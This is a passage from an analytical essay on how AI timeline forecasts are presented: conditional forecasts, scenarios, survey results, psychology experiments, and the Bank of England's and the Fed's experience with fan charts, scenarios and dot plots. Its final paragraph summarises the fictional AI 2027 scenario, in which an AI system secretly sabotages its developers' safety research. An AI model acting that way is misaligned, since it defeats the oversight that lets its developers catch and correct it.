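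If players had taken "low confidence" as a reason to move each probability towards 50%, cutting the power would still have been the right choice when the forecast showed 50% or 75%. Their reluctance looks more like a general loss of trust in the forecast, and Fygenson and colleagues similarly conclude that the caption made people less certain about which action the forecast warranted. Trusting the forecast less was a mistake in the game, because the outcomes followed the displayed percentages regardless of the caption.

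The "low confidence" caption would often be accurate for AI, because few forecasters could claim high confidence in an arrival date. But the experiment gives forecasters a reason to be specific about their doubt. The caption alone may make people hesitate over a high risk they would otherwise have acted on, whereas a sentence on what is missing, and which way it could move the forecast, helps them take the doubt into account. The British ratings already include such a statement, in which analysts name the source of the remaining uncertainty and its effect on the judgement.

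## Conditional forecasts and scenarios, and the experiments on them

An analyst who says what new evidence would change a judgement is close to making a conditional forecast, which is a probability or date that holds only if a stated condition is met. Conditional forecasts divide the range of possible outcomes into branches, and a scenario describes one branch as a story. Both formats make a forecaster's assumptions visible. But readers can drop a condition as easily as an interval, and a well-told story can seem much more likely than it is.

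### Adding up the branches

To get an overall probability from conditional ones, a forecaster multiplies the probability of each scenario by the probability of the event in that scenario, then adds the results. Suppose she gives a 30% chance that governments will restrict the training of large AI models. She puts the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 20% if they do and 60% if they don't. Her overall probability is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 48%. This method is valid only if the scenarios don't overlap and together cover every possibility.

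Anyone who quotes her 60% without the condition overstates her forecast by 12 points. The 40-point difference between her two conditional figures also isn't necessarily the effect she expects restrictions to have. Governments might impose them after an accident that had already slowed the companies down, and the accident would then explain part of the difference.

### A median of 2050, on one condition

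The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute first asked how likely it was that most members of its panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It then asked when this would happen, assuming that it did. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and the year 2050.

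Multiplying the two answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, because the other branch, in which the panel doesn't agree before 2100, contributes nothing. The institute also published the 25% and 75% dates, so the same multiplication gives more points on the curve:

| Date | Probability if it happens before 2100 | Approximate overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
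| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065, or in about 2057 if it rises steadily between those dates. "Experts say 2050" therefore puts the median about seven years too early, and it leaves out the one-in-five chance that the panel won't agree this century. The institute states the condition clearly in its text but omits it from the heading for the result, which describes "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" and is what a journalist in a hurry would quote.

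The figures in the last column are approximate because they are products of medians, which can differ from the median of each person's product. Suppose three panellists give probabilities of 95%, 80% and 40% that the event happens before 2100 and, if it does, probabilities of 60%, 20% and 50% that it happens by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' overall probabilities are 57%, 16% and 20%, with a median of 20%. Multiplying the medians would be exact if the panellists ranked in the same order on both questions. People who think AGI is likely this century probably tend to expect it sooner, so the real error may be small. The institute could avoid it by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

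To count as AGI, a system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half the panel then has to agree that such a system exists. AI could change a great deal before that happens, but a reader who sees only the year 2050 can't tell how demanding the definition is.

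### Economic growth under three speeds of progress

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used a complete set of scenarios for AI progress by 2030: slow, moderate and rapid. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

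On average, the economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. They also forecast American economic growth, first overall and then under each scenario. The table shows their overall forecasts and those for rapid progress. The ranges come from pooling the economists' individual distributions.

| Forecast | Overall | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
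| Median annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| 80% range, 2025–2029 | 0.7–4.6% | 1.2–6.4% |
| Median annual growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% |

A reader who saw only the 2.5% might conclude that economists expect AI to change little. The rapid scenario barely affects that figure because economists consider it so unlikely. If the medians combined like averages, growth in the other two scenarios would have to be about 2.4%, so the rapid scenario would raise the overall forecast by only about a tenth of a point. Reporting that economists expect growth of 3.5% would be the opposite mistake, because that forecast applies only if the rapid scenario occurs.

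Giving a separate forecast for each scenario also shows where people disagree, which one overall number per person cannot show. Two economists with different growth forecasts might disagree about how fast AI will improve, or about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the economic effects of very capable AI explained most of the differences between experts' long-run forecasts.

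Conditional forecasts and scenarios take more work and leave more room for error. The survey took eight hours on average. The researchers checked that each person's scenario probabilities added up to 100% and that the conditional forecasts were consistent with the overall one, and they let people who failed a check revise their answers. The corrections changed the combined forecasts only slightly, but a published table of branches needs the same checks.

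The percentage beside a scenario may not be its probability. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post about the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, objects that the institute reported the share of panellists expected to choose a scenario as if it were that scenario's probability. An answer of 25% for "rapid" could come from someone certain that a quarter of the panel will choose it, or from someone who sees a one-in-four chance that the whole panel will. The first person expects most of the panel to consider progress slower than that, while the second takes the rapid scenario seriously.

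### Looking for the events that would change a forecast

A condition is most useful when readers will learn within a few years whether it has been met. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find such conditions, using the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as a fall in the world population to below 5,000.

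The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named events that would substantially change that probability and had at least a 10% chance of happening. By default, the interviewer worked through three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, and asked for stronger warning signs at each. The answers form a tree in which every event shifts the probability of the final outcome. The researchers rewrote the suggestions as 75 precise forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their probability of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen.

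The value of a question about a warning sign depends on how likely the sign is to appear, as well as how much it would change the forecast. A forecaster might put a disaster at 10% and give a warning sign a 20% chance of appearing. If the sign would raise her forecast to 30%, its absence must lower it to 5%, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. On average, learning the answer would move her forecast by eight percentage points. A sign that would raise it to 90%, but has only a 1% chance of appearing, would move it by less than two points on average.

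The arithmetic also shows that if the appearance of a warning sign would raise a forecast, its failure to appear by the stated date must lower it. This tends to be easy to miss in a list of warning signs. If a forecaster publishes only the increase, readers have a reason to worry more when a sign appears but no reason to worry less when it doesn't.

Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. For questions that would resolve later, the ratio was eleven but was not statistically significant. The comparison favours the interview questions, because the websites' users chose questions that interested them and were not looking for signs of extinction. The ratings also came from only eight people, who spent no more than a minute on some of their forecasts.

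Even good questions resolved little of the uncertainty. The best one, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, scored 6.3% of the maximum possible value. The best of the websites' questions scored 0.3%. A forecaster who publishes a few conditions can therefore tell readers what to watch for, but most of the uncertainty will remain whatever happens.

Different readers also need forecasts conditional on different events. Experts worried about extinction wanted to know whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI with human goals, while the more sceptical superforecasters found evidence of actual harm more informative. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, on related work by the institute, also reports that sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would respond to demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

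Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) turned four of the best questions into "conditional pairs", which ask for the probability of extinction if an event happens and the probability if it doesn't. Two numbers side by side are harder to mistake for an overall forecast than one number after an "if". However, nobody seems to have tested whether readers remember the condition. McCaslin and colleagues studied only how informative the questions were to forecasters.

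### Scenarios without probabilities

Governments and international bodies often publish scenarios without probabilities. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios, written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 can do tasks that take people hours, but it needs a lot of help. If progress slows, AI can also do well-defined tasks that take people days. If progress continues, AI can do many professional tasks that take people a month, and if it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at mental work.

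The paper assigns no probabilities to its four scenarios because the evidence collected up to October 2025 was not enough to rule out any of them, and the experts consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of progress.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for British policymakers. It updates a set of scenarios from 2023. For that set, the office chose five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how widely people would use it, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The office removed those that made little sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the 2026 update, the office split one uncertainty in two and rewrote the evidence.

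The two sets divide the possibilities differently:

| Progress in AI by 2030 | OECD | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Progress Stalls | (none) |
| Slows | Progress Slows | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Continues | Progress Continues | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| Speeds up sharply | Progress Accelerates | Take-Off |

A reader who gives every scenario in a set equal weight will put the chance of a sharp acceleration at 25% after reading the OECD paper and 20% after reading the British one. The difference comes entirely from how the two papers divide the other possibilities. Equal weighting is an understandable guess, since some guides to the method advise choosing scenarios of roughly equal probability, according to the post *Scenario planning*.

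The British scenarios can't be given probabilities that add up to 100%, because they aren't mutually exclusive. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to combine elements of several, or to move from one to another. All five also leave out any action by the British government, so that departments can test policies against them. Each scenario is therefore conditional on the government not acting, and a minister who quotes Take-Off as what the government expects leaves out that condition.

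The office says that estimating each scenario's likelihood is outside the scope of its work, but it still writes in its main findings that AI will "likely" be more autonomous by 2030 and that a few companies are "expected" to go on dominating the market. These judgements describe what the scenarios have in common, and may be more useful than the scenarios themselves to someone who wants a forecast. A reader looking for a single prediction will also find them first.

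Scenarios without probabilities are also hard to update. The British document cites a February 2026 measurement in which AI succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take people 12 hours. That is probably evidence against the OECD's first scenario, in which progress largely stops at the level of late 2025. But without a starting probability, readers can't tell how much the evidence should matter, and nobody will be able to score the OECD paper's accuracy in 2030.

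### Why detail makes a story seem likelier

Every detail added to a scenario makes it less likely, because one more thing has to happen as described. If a scenario contains five developments and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten developments it falls to about 11%, so a reader can find every step convincing and still have good reason to think the scenario won't happen.

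People often rate two events together as more probable than one of them alone, an error that Tversky and Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In one of their experiments, a group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although any future with both an invasion and a suspension is also one with a suspension.

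The invasion supplies a reason for the break in relations, so the longer version makes a better story. People seem to judge a scenario by how well its events fit together, and detail usually improves the fit. The OECD's "progress accelerates" category covers many different futures. A version in which a named company automates its research in a particular year and a rival steals the result is much less likely, but many readers will find it easier to believe.

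Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports a related effect in political experts. Tetlock asked specialists to give probabilities for several possible futures of a country, such as Quebec leaving Canada, and then to imagine in detail how each could come about. Afterwards they rated many of the futures as more likely, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The effect was stronger among experts who were open to many ideas, whom Tetlock called foxes, than among those committed to one big theory.

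Scaling the probabilities back to 100% doesn't restore the original forecast. Suppose an expert gives three futures probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, then raises them to 75%, 45% and 30% after imagining each future. These add up to 150%, so scaling them gives 50%, 30% and 20%. The probability of the least likely future has doubled, although the expert has learned nothing new. The change could be an improvement if the expert had been too sure of the first future, or a mistake if the original numbers were sound.

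### Experiments on scenarios and confidence

People who use scenarios expect that reading several conflicting stories will make someone less certain about any one of them. There is little evidence for this. Phadnis and colleagues (2015) searched the literature and found only three experiments on whether scenario planning changes managers' judgement, all of them on students. Two of these tested its effect on confidence, and they reached opposite conclusions.

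The study favourable to scenarios was Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), which reports two experiments on the ranges people give for uncertain quantities and two on whether their beliefs are consistent. He concluded that scenarios work by setting one bias against another. People usually give ranges that are too narrow because extreme outcomes seem far-fetched. A detailed story makes an extreme outcome seem likelier than it should (the conjunction fallacy), so people widen their ranges to include it.

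In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) gave 186 people one scenario, two scenarios or none, then asked them to forecast a quantity over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were just as confident as those who read one.

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because confidence in a forecast is different from the range of outcomes one considers possible. Kuhn and Sniezek measured both, and found that the number and type of scenarios affected people's uncertainty about the quantity being forecast. So a person who reads two scenarios can give a wider range and also feel surer that they understand the problem. A reader of AI scenarios would then expect a broader spread of dates, as the forecaster intended, but might be less willing to revise it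 later.

### Optimistic and pessimistic stories beside the data

In other experiments, people saw stories together with a graph of past figures. *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) cites two that found the same rise in confidence. Schnaars and Topol (1987) gave people optimistic, pessimistic and middling scenarios, which made them more confident in their point forecasts but did not make the forecasts more accurate. Önkal, Sayım and Gönül (2013) found that scenarios also raised confidence when people forecast a range instead of a single figure.

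For their own experiment, Goodwin and his colleagues recruited 68 business students who were taking a forecasting course. Each student saw graphs of 20 weeks of sales for six phones and tablets and forecast demand for the following week. Some saw only the graphs. Others also read an optimistic and a pessimistic story about each product, in either mild or strong versions. The students then said how sure they were that demand would be within 5% of their forecast, and decided how many of each product to make.

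The researchers had invented the sales figures by adding random variation to a constant 125 units, with a standard deviation of 12.5 units for three of the products and 25 for the rest. They then calculated the standard deviation implied by each student's stated confidence. For example, a forecast of 140 with 80% confidence that demand will be between 133 and 147 implies a standard deviation of about 5.5.

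| Information | Students | Average forecast error | Implied standard deviation (true value 12.5) | Implied standard deviation (true value 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs only | 23 | 16.9 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Graphs and mild stories | 23 | 24.3 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Graphs and strong stories | 22 | 23.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 |

The stories made forecast errors about 40% larger, which led to worse production decisions. They did not reliably reduce overconfidence. Every group behaved as if the standard deviation were about five or six units, when it was actually 12.5 or 25, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

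Goodwin and colleagues think the students paid attention to whichever story matched the latest sales figure and discounted the other. If sales had just risen, the optimistic story seemed to explain the rise, and the student forecast that it would last. People already give too much weight to the latest point on a graph, and a matching story gives them another reason to do so. The errors went in both directions, so the students were not simply choosing the optimistic story.

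Readers of AI scenarios could easily make the same mistake. Someone who reads the British scenarios in the week an impressive new model is released may find Take-Off convincing, while someone who reads them after a disappointing release may prefer Slow Burn. In that case, publishing both scenarios would not stop readers from reducing the forecast to one outcome, because each reader would keep the scenario that fit the latest news.

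The experiment put scenarios at a disadvantage, however, because average demand never changed. Neither story could contain useful information, and anyone who acted on one was bound to do worse. AI progress can speed up or slow down, and a scenario may describe a cause that the past figures don't show. The students also forecast only one week ahead. The fifty-year forecasts in Kuhn and Sniezek are closer in length to most AI timelines, and the stories raised confidence there too.

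Reading one scenario also affects how people judge another. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* describes two experiments in which people forecast product demand and a stock index, assuming that a best or worst case would come true. Their forecasts for one scenario depended on whether they had also seen the opposite one, even though an optimistic scenario doesn't change what would follow from a pessimistic one. Giving a scenario two endings may therefore make each look more extreme than it would alone. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote two endings for *AI 2027*, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* gives two to every scenario.

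### Using scenarios to test plans

Most of these experiments judged scenarios by whether they improved forecasts or the ranges around them, but the Government Office for Science intends its scenarios for testing policies. A department imagines an existing policy operating in each of the five futures and looks for where it fails. For example, a retraining scheme that works in Augmented Growth might fail in Transformation Economy, where far more people lose their jobs. The department can find this weakness regardless of how likely that future is.

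The office argues that in some situations even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that no amount of data or calculation will produce reliable probabilities. Publishing probabilities could also defeat the purpose of the exercise. If the office gave the Take-Off scenario a 10% chance, busy departments might skip it, even though a policy's worst failure may occur in that scenario. This is a good reason to omit probabilities while people look for weaknesses. Omitting them also avoids asking experts for figures that would rise as they added detail to the stories.

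The case for leaving out probabilities is weaker when a department has to pay for a remedy. If a change improves a policy in all five futures, nobody needs probabilities to approve it. But suppose a safeguard costs £10 million, prevents £50 million of damage in Take-Off and is useless otherwise. It is worth buying on average only if Take-Off has more than a 20% chance of happening. The department doesn't need an exact probability, but it does have to decide whether the probability is above 20%. If the office hasn't offered a view, officials will form their own, probably just after reading a vivid account of Take-Off.

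A department looking for a probability of Take-Off would find no direct match in the survey by Karger and colleagues, where economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance. The economists were judging a scenario in which robots can assist in any home or factory in the world, while the British trajectory that contains Take-Off is defined only by mental tasks. Take-Off also includes unsafe AI systems, widespread job losses and an international race, each of which makes it less likely than rapid progress alone.

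## What happened when central banks and climate science used these formats

Central banks and climate scientists have published fan charts, individual forecasts and scenarios for years, to readers with money or policies at stake. Their experience shows which figures people picked out, and whether an institution could keep a format going. It can't show what the same readers would have believed after seeing a different format, because nobody randomly assigned readers to formats. Institutions also tend to change format after a bad forecast or at the start of a crisis, so comparing before and after mixes the effect of the format with the effect of events. Aikman and Barwell, in *The Bernanke Review*, a 2024 collection of essays by people who follow the Bank of England, report one economist's view that the format made no difference to the Bank's handling of the recent surge in inflation, because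 its judgements about the economy would have driven its decisions however it had presented those judgements.

### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England introduced the modern form of its fan chart in February 1996. The Monetary Policy Committee, the nine people who set the UK's interest rates, started from the forecast errors of roughly the past ten years and adjusted the fan by judgement. They could widen it, or skew it so that more of the probability lay on one side of the central line, which was the mode. The Bank also published the mean, and the gap between the two showed which way the committee thought the risks were skewed.

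Kate Barker, who sat on the committee from 2001 to 2010, describes in Aikman and Barwell's collection how this worked in practice. In the early 2000s the statistician Ken Wallis criticised the inflation fan charts as biased and too wide. After the financial crisis produced outcomes that the charts had shown as fairly improbable, the committee widened them. Barker recalls that, while she was a member, it never seemed appropriate to say that the committee had become less uncertain. If a committee feels able to widen its bands but not narrow them, they will eventually be too wide.

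In 2023 the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. He concluded in April 2024 that the fan charts "have weak conceptual foundations" and "receive little attention from the public", and that the Bank should eliminate them. He found little data or analysis behind the committee's adjustments to the charts' width and skew, and thought the Bank could convey the useful information in the charts more directly.

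Bernanke also wanted the Bank to give its central forecast less emphasis, because the forecast assumed that interest rates would follow the path that financial markets expected, even when the committee expected something else. He recommended publishing alternative scenarios beside it and describing the risks in words. On the day the review came out, the Bank of England (2024) committed to act on all 12 of his recommendations.

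### The case for keeping them

Several contributors to Aikman and Barwell's collection thought the Bank would lose something by dropping the fan chart. David Aikman, a former Bank economist, called it an efficient way to show the central outlook, the uncertainty and the balance of risks together. His strongest argument was that it helps outsiders hold the Bank accountable. If a fan should contain 90% of outcomes, they can check whether about 90 of every 100 outcomes fall inside it. He could see no comparable test for a set of scenarios.

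Richard Barwell objected that a central bank should base policy on the mean of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Scenarios can illustrate what might go wrong, but they can't locate that mean, and any one scenario is very unlikely to happen as written. He accepted that the committee had found the fan hard to calibrate, but thought the effort worthwhile because it made members think about the whole distribution. Charles Goodhart, another former committee member, argued that there are so many possible scenarios that choosing among them is even more arbitrary than drawing a fan.

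Supporters of scenarios also had good arguments. Barker thought the fan charts had probably outlived their usefulness in their existing form, partly because a single fan combines unrelated uncertainties, whereas a scenario can isolate one. She also noted that a very wide fan can make less informed readers think the Bank doesn't know what it is doing, which is how Ord's imagined policymaker reacted to a broad AI forecast. But Barker doubted that any format would stop commentators from focusing on the central path, and she wanted to keep a redesigned fan around it.

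Sushil Wadhwani, also a former committee member, pointed out that only a tiny fraction of the British population reads the Bank's publications. Most of the evidence on what happened next concerns traders, analysts and financial journalists, who are paid to read central bank reports closely, so it contains little information about the public.

### An awkward start for scenarios

In September 2024 the committee outlined three ways inflation might develop. In the first, inflation would fade without much help from high interest rates. In the second, the economy would have to weaken for a time. In the third, lasting changes in the economy would keep interest rates high for longer.

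The early results were poor, according to Robinson's article for the financial news agency MNI, *BOE's New Scenarios Risk Clouding Rate Message*. Two newspapers interviewed the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, and neither referred clearly to the three cases. One quoted him saying the Bank could be "a bit more aggressive" with rate cuts if inflation kept falling, while the other stressed that cuts would be gradual. The pound fell after the first interview and steadied when the Bank's chief economist, Huw Pill, said the next day that he thought the second case most likely.

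Bailey's remark was a conditional forecast, but readers seem to have missed or discounted the "if". Robinson then sorted the committee's members by the case each seemed to prefer, as many analysts would later do. He warned that the three cases would not fully capture what any member thought.

The Bank adopted a fuller version in 2025. By November it was publishing a central projection with a separate set of "risks and scenarios" around it, according to the broker Pepperstone's *November 2025 BoE Review* (2025). The general press still led with the central figures. Inman's Guardian article *Reeves faces a bumpy 2026, but the outlook isn't all bleak* (2025) began with inflation falling from a peak of 3.8% to the 2% target some time in 2027. Sledge's GB News story *Bank of England cuts UK growth outlook to 0.9 per cent*, published in February 2026, began with the central figures for growth and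 unemployment. Both describe the central projection fairly, and two articles are a small sample, but they fit Barker's prediction that placing scenarios beside a central path would not shift attention away from it.

### Three scenarios and no central forecast

In April 2026, with war in the Middle East driving up energy prices, the Bank of England went further than Bernanke had proposed. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) that month contained three scenarios and designated none of them as central. The scenarios differed mainly in energy prices and in "second-round effects", which occur when workers and firms respond to higher energy costs by raising wages and other prices.

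| Scenario | Energy prices | Second-round effects | Peak inflation | Inflation in the second quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fall as futures markets expected | None | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| B | Same peak as A, then a slower fall | Modest | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| C | Rise sharply and stay high | Strong | 6.2% | 5.6% |

In his speech *Central reservations*, committee member Alan Taylor described the reaction to the decision as mostly positive. He could recall only one recent precedent, in May 2020, when the pandemic led the Bank to replace its central projection and fan chart with a single "illustrative scenario". Pepperstone's *April 2026 BoE Review* (2026) complained that the scenarios put peak inflation anywhere from 3.6% to 6.2%, and that the ranges for growth and unemployment were so wide that they were hardly worth publishing.

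With no official central forecast to quote, news agencies reported the alternatives, and Reuters (2026) summarised all three scenarios by letter. But the committee's members had explained in the minutes how much weight they gave each scenario, and reporters and analysts quickly focused on those statements. Khaleej Times' *Bank of England holds rates, warns of inflation threat from Iran war* reported that Bailey thought Scenario B the most likely but gave some weight to Scenario C, and that about half of the other members who had voted to hold rates also put most weight on Scenario B.

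Over the following months, "Scenario B" became shorthand for the outlook. In May, committee member Swati Dhingra said that rates were probably high enough if "Scenario B" took place. investingLive (2026), which reported her remark, explained that B was the "moderate" case, between a mild one and a severe one. In July, an analyst quoted in LiveSquawk's *BoE Set To Hold Rates As Markets Focus On Vote Split* argued that the economy "currently sits in Scenario B".

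Dhingra used the label carefully, keeping the condition, while the analyst used it more like a forecast. "Moderate" is misleading if it suggests the middle of the range, because B's inflation peak was only 0.1 points above A's but 2.5 points below C's. Readers probably tend to take the middle of three ordered scenarios as the most likely, but the OECD's four AI scenarios have no middle one.

In November the Bank expected inflation of around 5% in the second quarter of 2027. Scenario B had put it at 3.2% and Scenario C at 5.6%, so within about six months the Bank's expectation had moved closer to C, which most people had set aside. This doesn't prove that C was the better guess in April, because the November figure is itself a forecast and assumes a different path for interest rates. But it does show why Bailey's "some weight" on C was worth repeating to readers who might otherwise have kept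 only Scenario B.

There is less evidence that financial markets adopted one scenario. Peel Hunt's *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report* (2026) records that traders reduced the number of quarter-point rate rises they expected by year-end from 3 to 2.6. Newsquawk's *BoE Review* attributes the mild reaction partly to Scenario A, which implied leaving rates unchanged for a while, and partly to the committee's 8–1 vote. The vote and the scenarios were published together, so their effects on prices can't be separated.

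### The return of the central line

The Bank of England left out its central projection for only one report. In July 2026 it "returned to presenting a central scenario", Herrera (2026) wrote in a Scotiabank note, *BoE Holds, Shows Limited Inflation Worries*. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) also has a central projection, which most of the committee considers a reasonable baseline. It adds two scenarios, one in which energy prices rise sharply again and another in which demand weakens and second-round effects never appear.

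The Bank also still publishes the fan charts, more than two years after Bernanke recommended eliminating them, but it has dropped the part he criticised most. The width of the fan is now based only on forecast errors since 2004, excluding the pandemic, and the committee no longer skews the fan to show which way it thinks the risks lean. Outsiders can still check the bands against outcomes, as Aikman wanted. But readers have to learn what is unusual about the present situation from the scenarios and the text, because the bands don't show it.

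For the end of 2027, the central projection has inflation at 4.0%, the weaker demand scenario at 3.6% and the energy scenario at 5.5%. The energy scenario is much further from the central projection than the weaker demand scenario is, which suggests that the risks lean upwards. But without probabilities, readers can't tell by how much, and this is the information that Barwell expected the Bank to lose. If these were the only three possibilities and the two alternative scenarios each had a 20% chance, mean inflation would be about 4.2%. If the energy scenario had a 40% chance and the weaker demand scenario 10%, the mean would be about 4.6%.

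Former committee members nevertheless defend the new approach in Central Banking's *BoE's scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members* (2026), arguing that scenarios remain the best way to forecast the likely path of monetary policy and suit such uncertain times. The November report also gives a reason to be cautious about showing a central line alone, because the Bank had raised its projection for inflation at the end of 2027 from 2.1% to 4.0% since July. In the experiment by McMahon and colleagues, a fan chart did most to keep people close to the bank's forecast when there were large upward misses, but nobody has measured whether it did so this time.

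AI forecasters can learn more from this history about how to maintain a format than about how well readers understand it. The Bank found it hard to go without a central forecast for long, even though it had a large professional staff and published a report every three months. A small forecasting group that publishes only scenarios should expect someone to ask which one it considers most likely, and it would help to have an answer ready.

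### The Federal Reserve's dots

The US Federal Reserve shows individual policymakers' views in a chart known as the dot plot, which it first published in January 2012. Up to 19 officials each write down the interest rate they would consider appropriate at the end of each of the next few years if the economy develops as they expect. The Fed prints each answer as an anonymous dot. Since 2015 it has also printed the median in an accompanying table, and headlines usually report that figure.

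The Fed's June 2024 projections show how a median can hide disagreement. Four officials expected no rate cuts that year, seven expected one and eight expected two. The median was one cut, and many news stories reported that the Fed expected a single cut, although more officials had chosen two. By December the Fed had cut rates by a full percentage point, equivalent to four ordinary cuts and more than any official had expected.

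That outcome doesn't mean the officials were badly calibrated, because the dots, like a histogram of median dates, didn't show how sure each official was. Officials were still using the chart in December 2025, when the dots for the end of 2026 ran from 2.1% to 3.9%, with a median of 3.4%.

Economists disagree about whether Britain should copy the Fed's dot plot. In Aikman and Barwell's collection, Jagjit Chadha argued that publishing interest rate paths or dots would make the Bank's handling of risks much clearer, and Jumana Saleheen thought individual forecasts would make committee members more accountable. Adrian Pagan warned that people in Australia had treated a suggested path for interest rates as what would happen, and had made decisions on that basis. Bernanke, who had helped to introduce the dot plot, was not worried that people would mistake such a path for a promise. But MNI reported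 his advice that any British projection should "not be the Fed dot plots" but a collective path like the one Sweden's central bank publishes.

A collective path gives readers a coherent story, but they can easily quote it as a single line. Barwell suggested publishing the path inside a fan chart so that nobody would mistake it for a commitment. The Fed's experience suggests that people will quote the median of a set of AI forecasts even if the publisher shows every individual answer, especially if the median is printed alongside them.

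### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Climate science has a longer record of using scenarios without probabilities. Around 2011, researchers chose four standard pathways for greenhouse gases up to 2100 so that different climate models could use the same inputs. The highest, RCP8.5, was named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it would cause by the end of the century. It came from the upper end of the range of futures without climate policy, and nobody assigned it a probability.

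Scientists had already argued over whether to assign probabilities to emissions scenarios. In 2001 the climatologist Stephen Schneider, writing about an earlier set of scenarios, warned that if experts did not assign probabilities, users would make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on those scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices, and that the kind of probabilities used in natural science do not suit them. The IPCC's verbal scale did not settle this disagreement, because authors mostly applied it to the effects of a given emissions pathway, not to the pathway itself.

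Many researchers, journalists and policymakers then called RCP8.5 "business as usual", which implied that it was the likely outcome if nothing changed. In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that the pathway had been meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. It required coal use to increase about fivefold by 2100 and led to nearly 5°C of warming, while they thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C. They asked researchers to include more plausible pathways in their studies and to label the highest one clearly as an unlikely worst case.

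Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the pathway later that year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They calculated that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of RCP8.5, and that RCP8.5 was also the best match for emissions expected through mid-century under existing and announced policies. Hausfather and Peters answered that this match depended heavily on land-use emissions, and that the pathway exaggerated future fossil fuel emissions. The two sides were partly answering different questions, since a pathway can fit fairly well until 2050, which matters for planning a sea wall or a reservoir, and still be a poor guide to 2100.

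In 2021 the IPCC judged the likelihood of emissions as high as those in the extreme pathway to be low, given recent changes in the energy sector, though it noted that natural feedbacks could still produce high concentrations of greenhouse gases. By then the pathway was about a decade old, and a large body of research relied on it. The pathway was useful in that research because a strong signal is easier to detect in a climate model, but presenting the results as the expected future caused problems.

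The same could happen to AI scenarios. Readers could easily assume from its name that the OECD's "Progress Continues" scenario is the default, although the OECD paper doesn't rank its scenarios by likelihood. Forecasters can't control what other people call their scenarios, but if they stated even a rough probability for each one, anyone who objected to a nickname could cite it.

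## What the press and readers did with AI forecasts published in these formats

Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with two endings, a set of numerical forecasts and a footnote about their later medians, all formats meant to stop readers from taking away a single year. Nine months later they were correcting newspapers that had still fixed on 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had chosen the scenario's name themselves, whereas other people gave RCP8.5 its misleading nickname.

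### Two endings with the same date

The story starts in mid-2025 and follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. During 2027 its AI systems automate coding and then AI research. China steals a copy of one of them and stays a few months behind. OpenBrain's staff then notice signs that the newest system is sabotaging their safety research. Someone quits and leaks a memo to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

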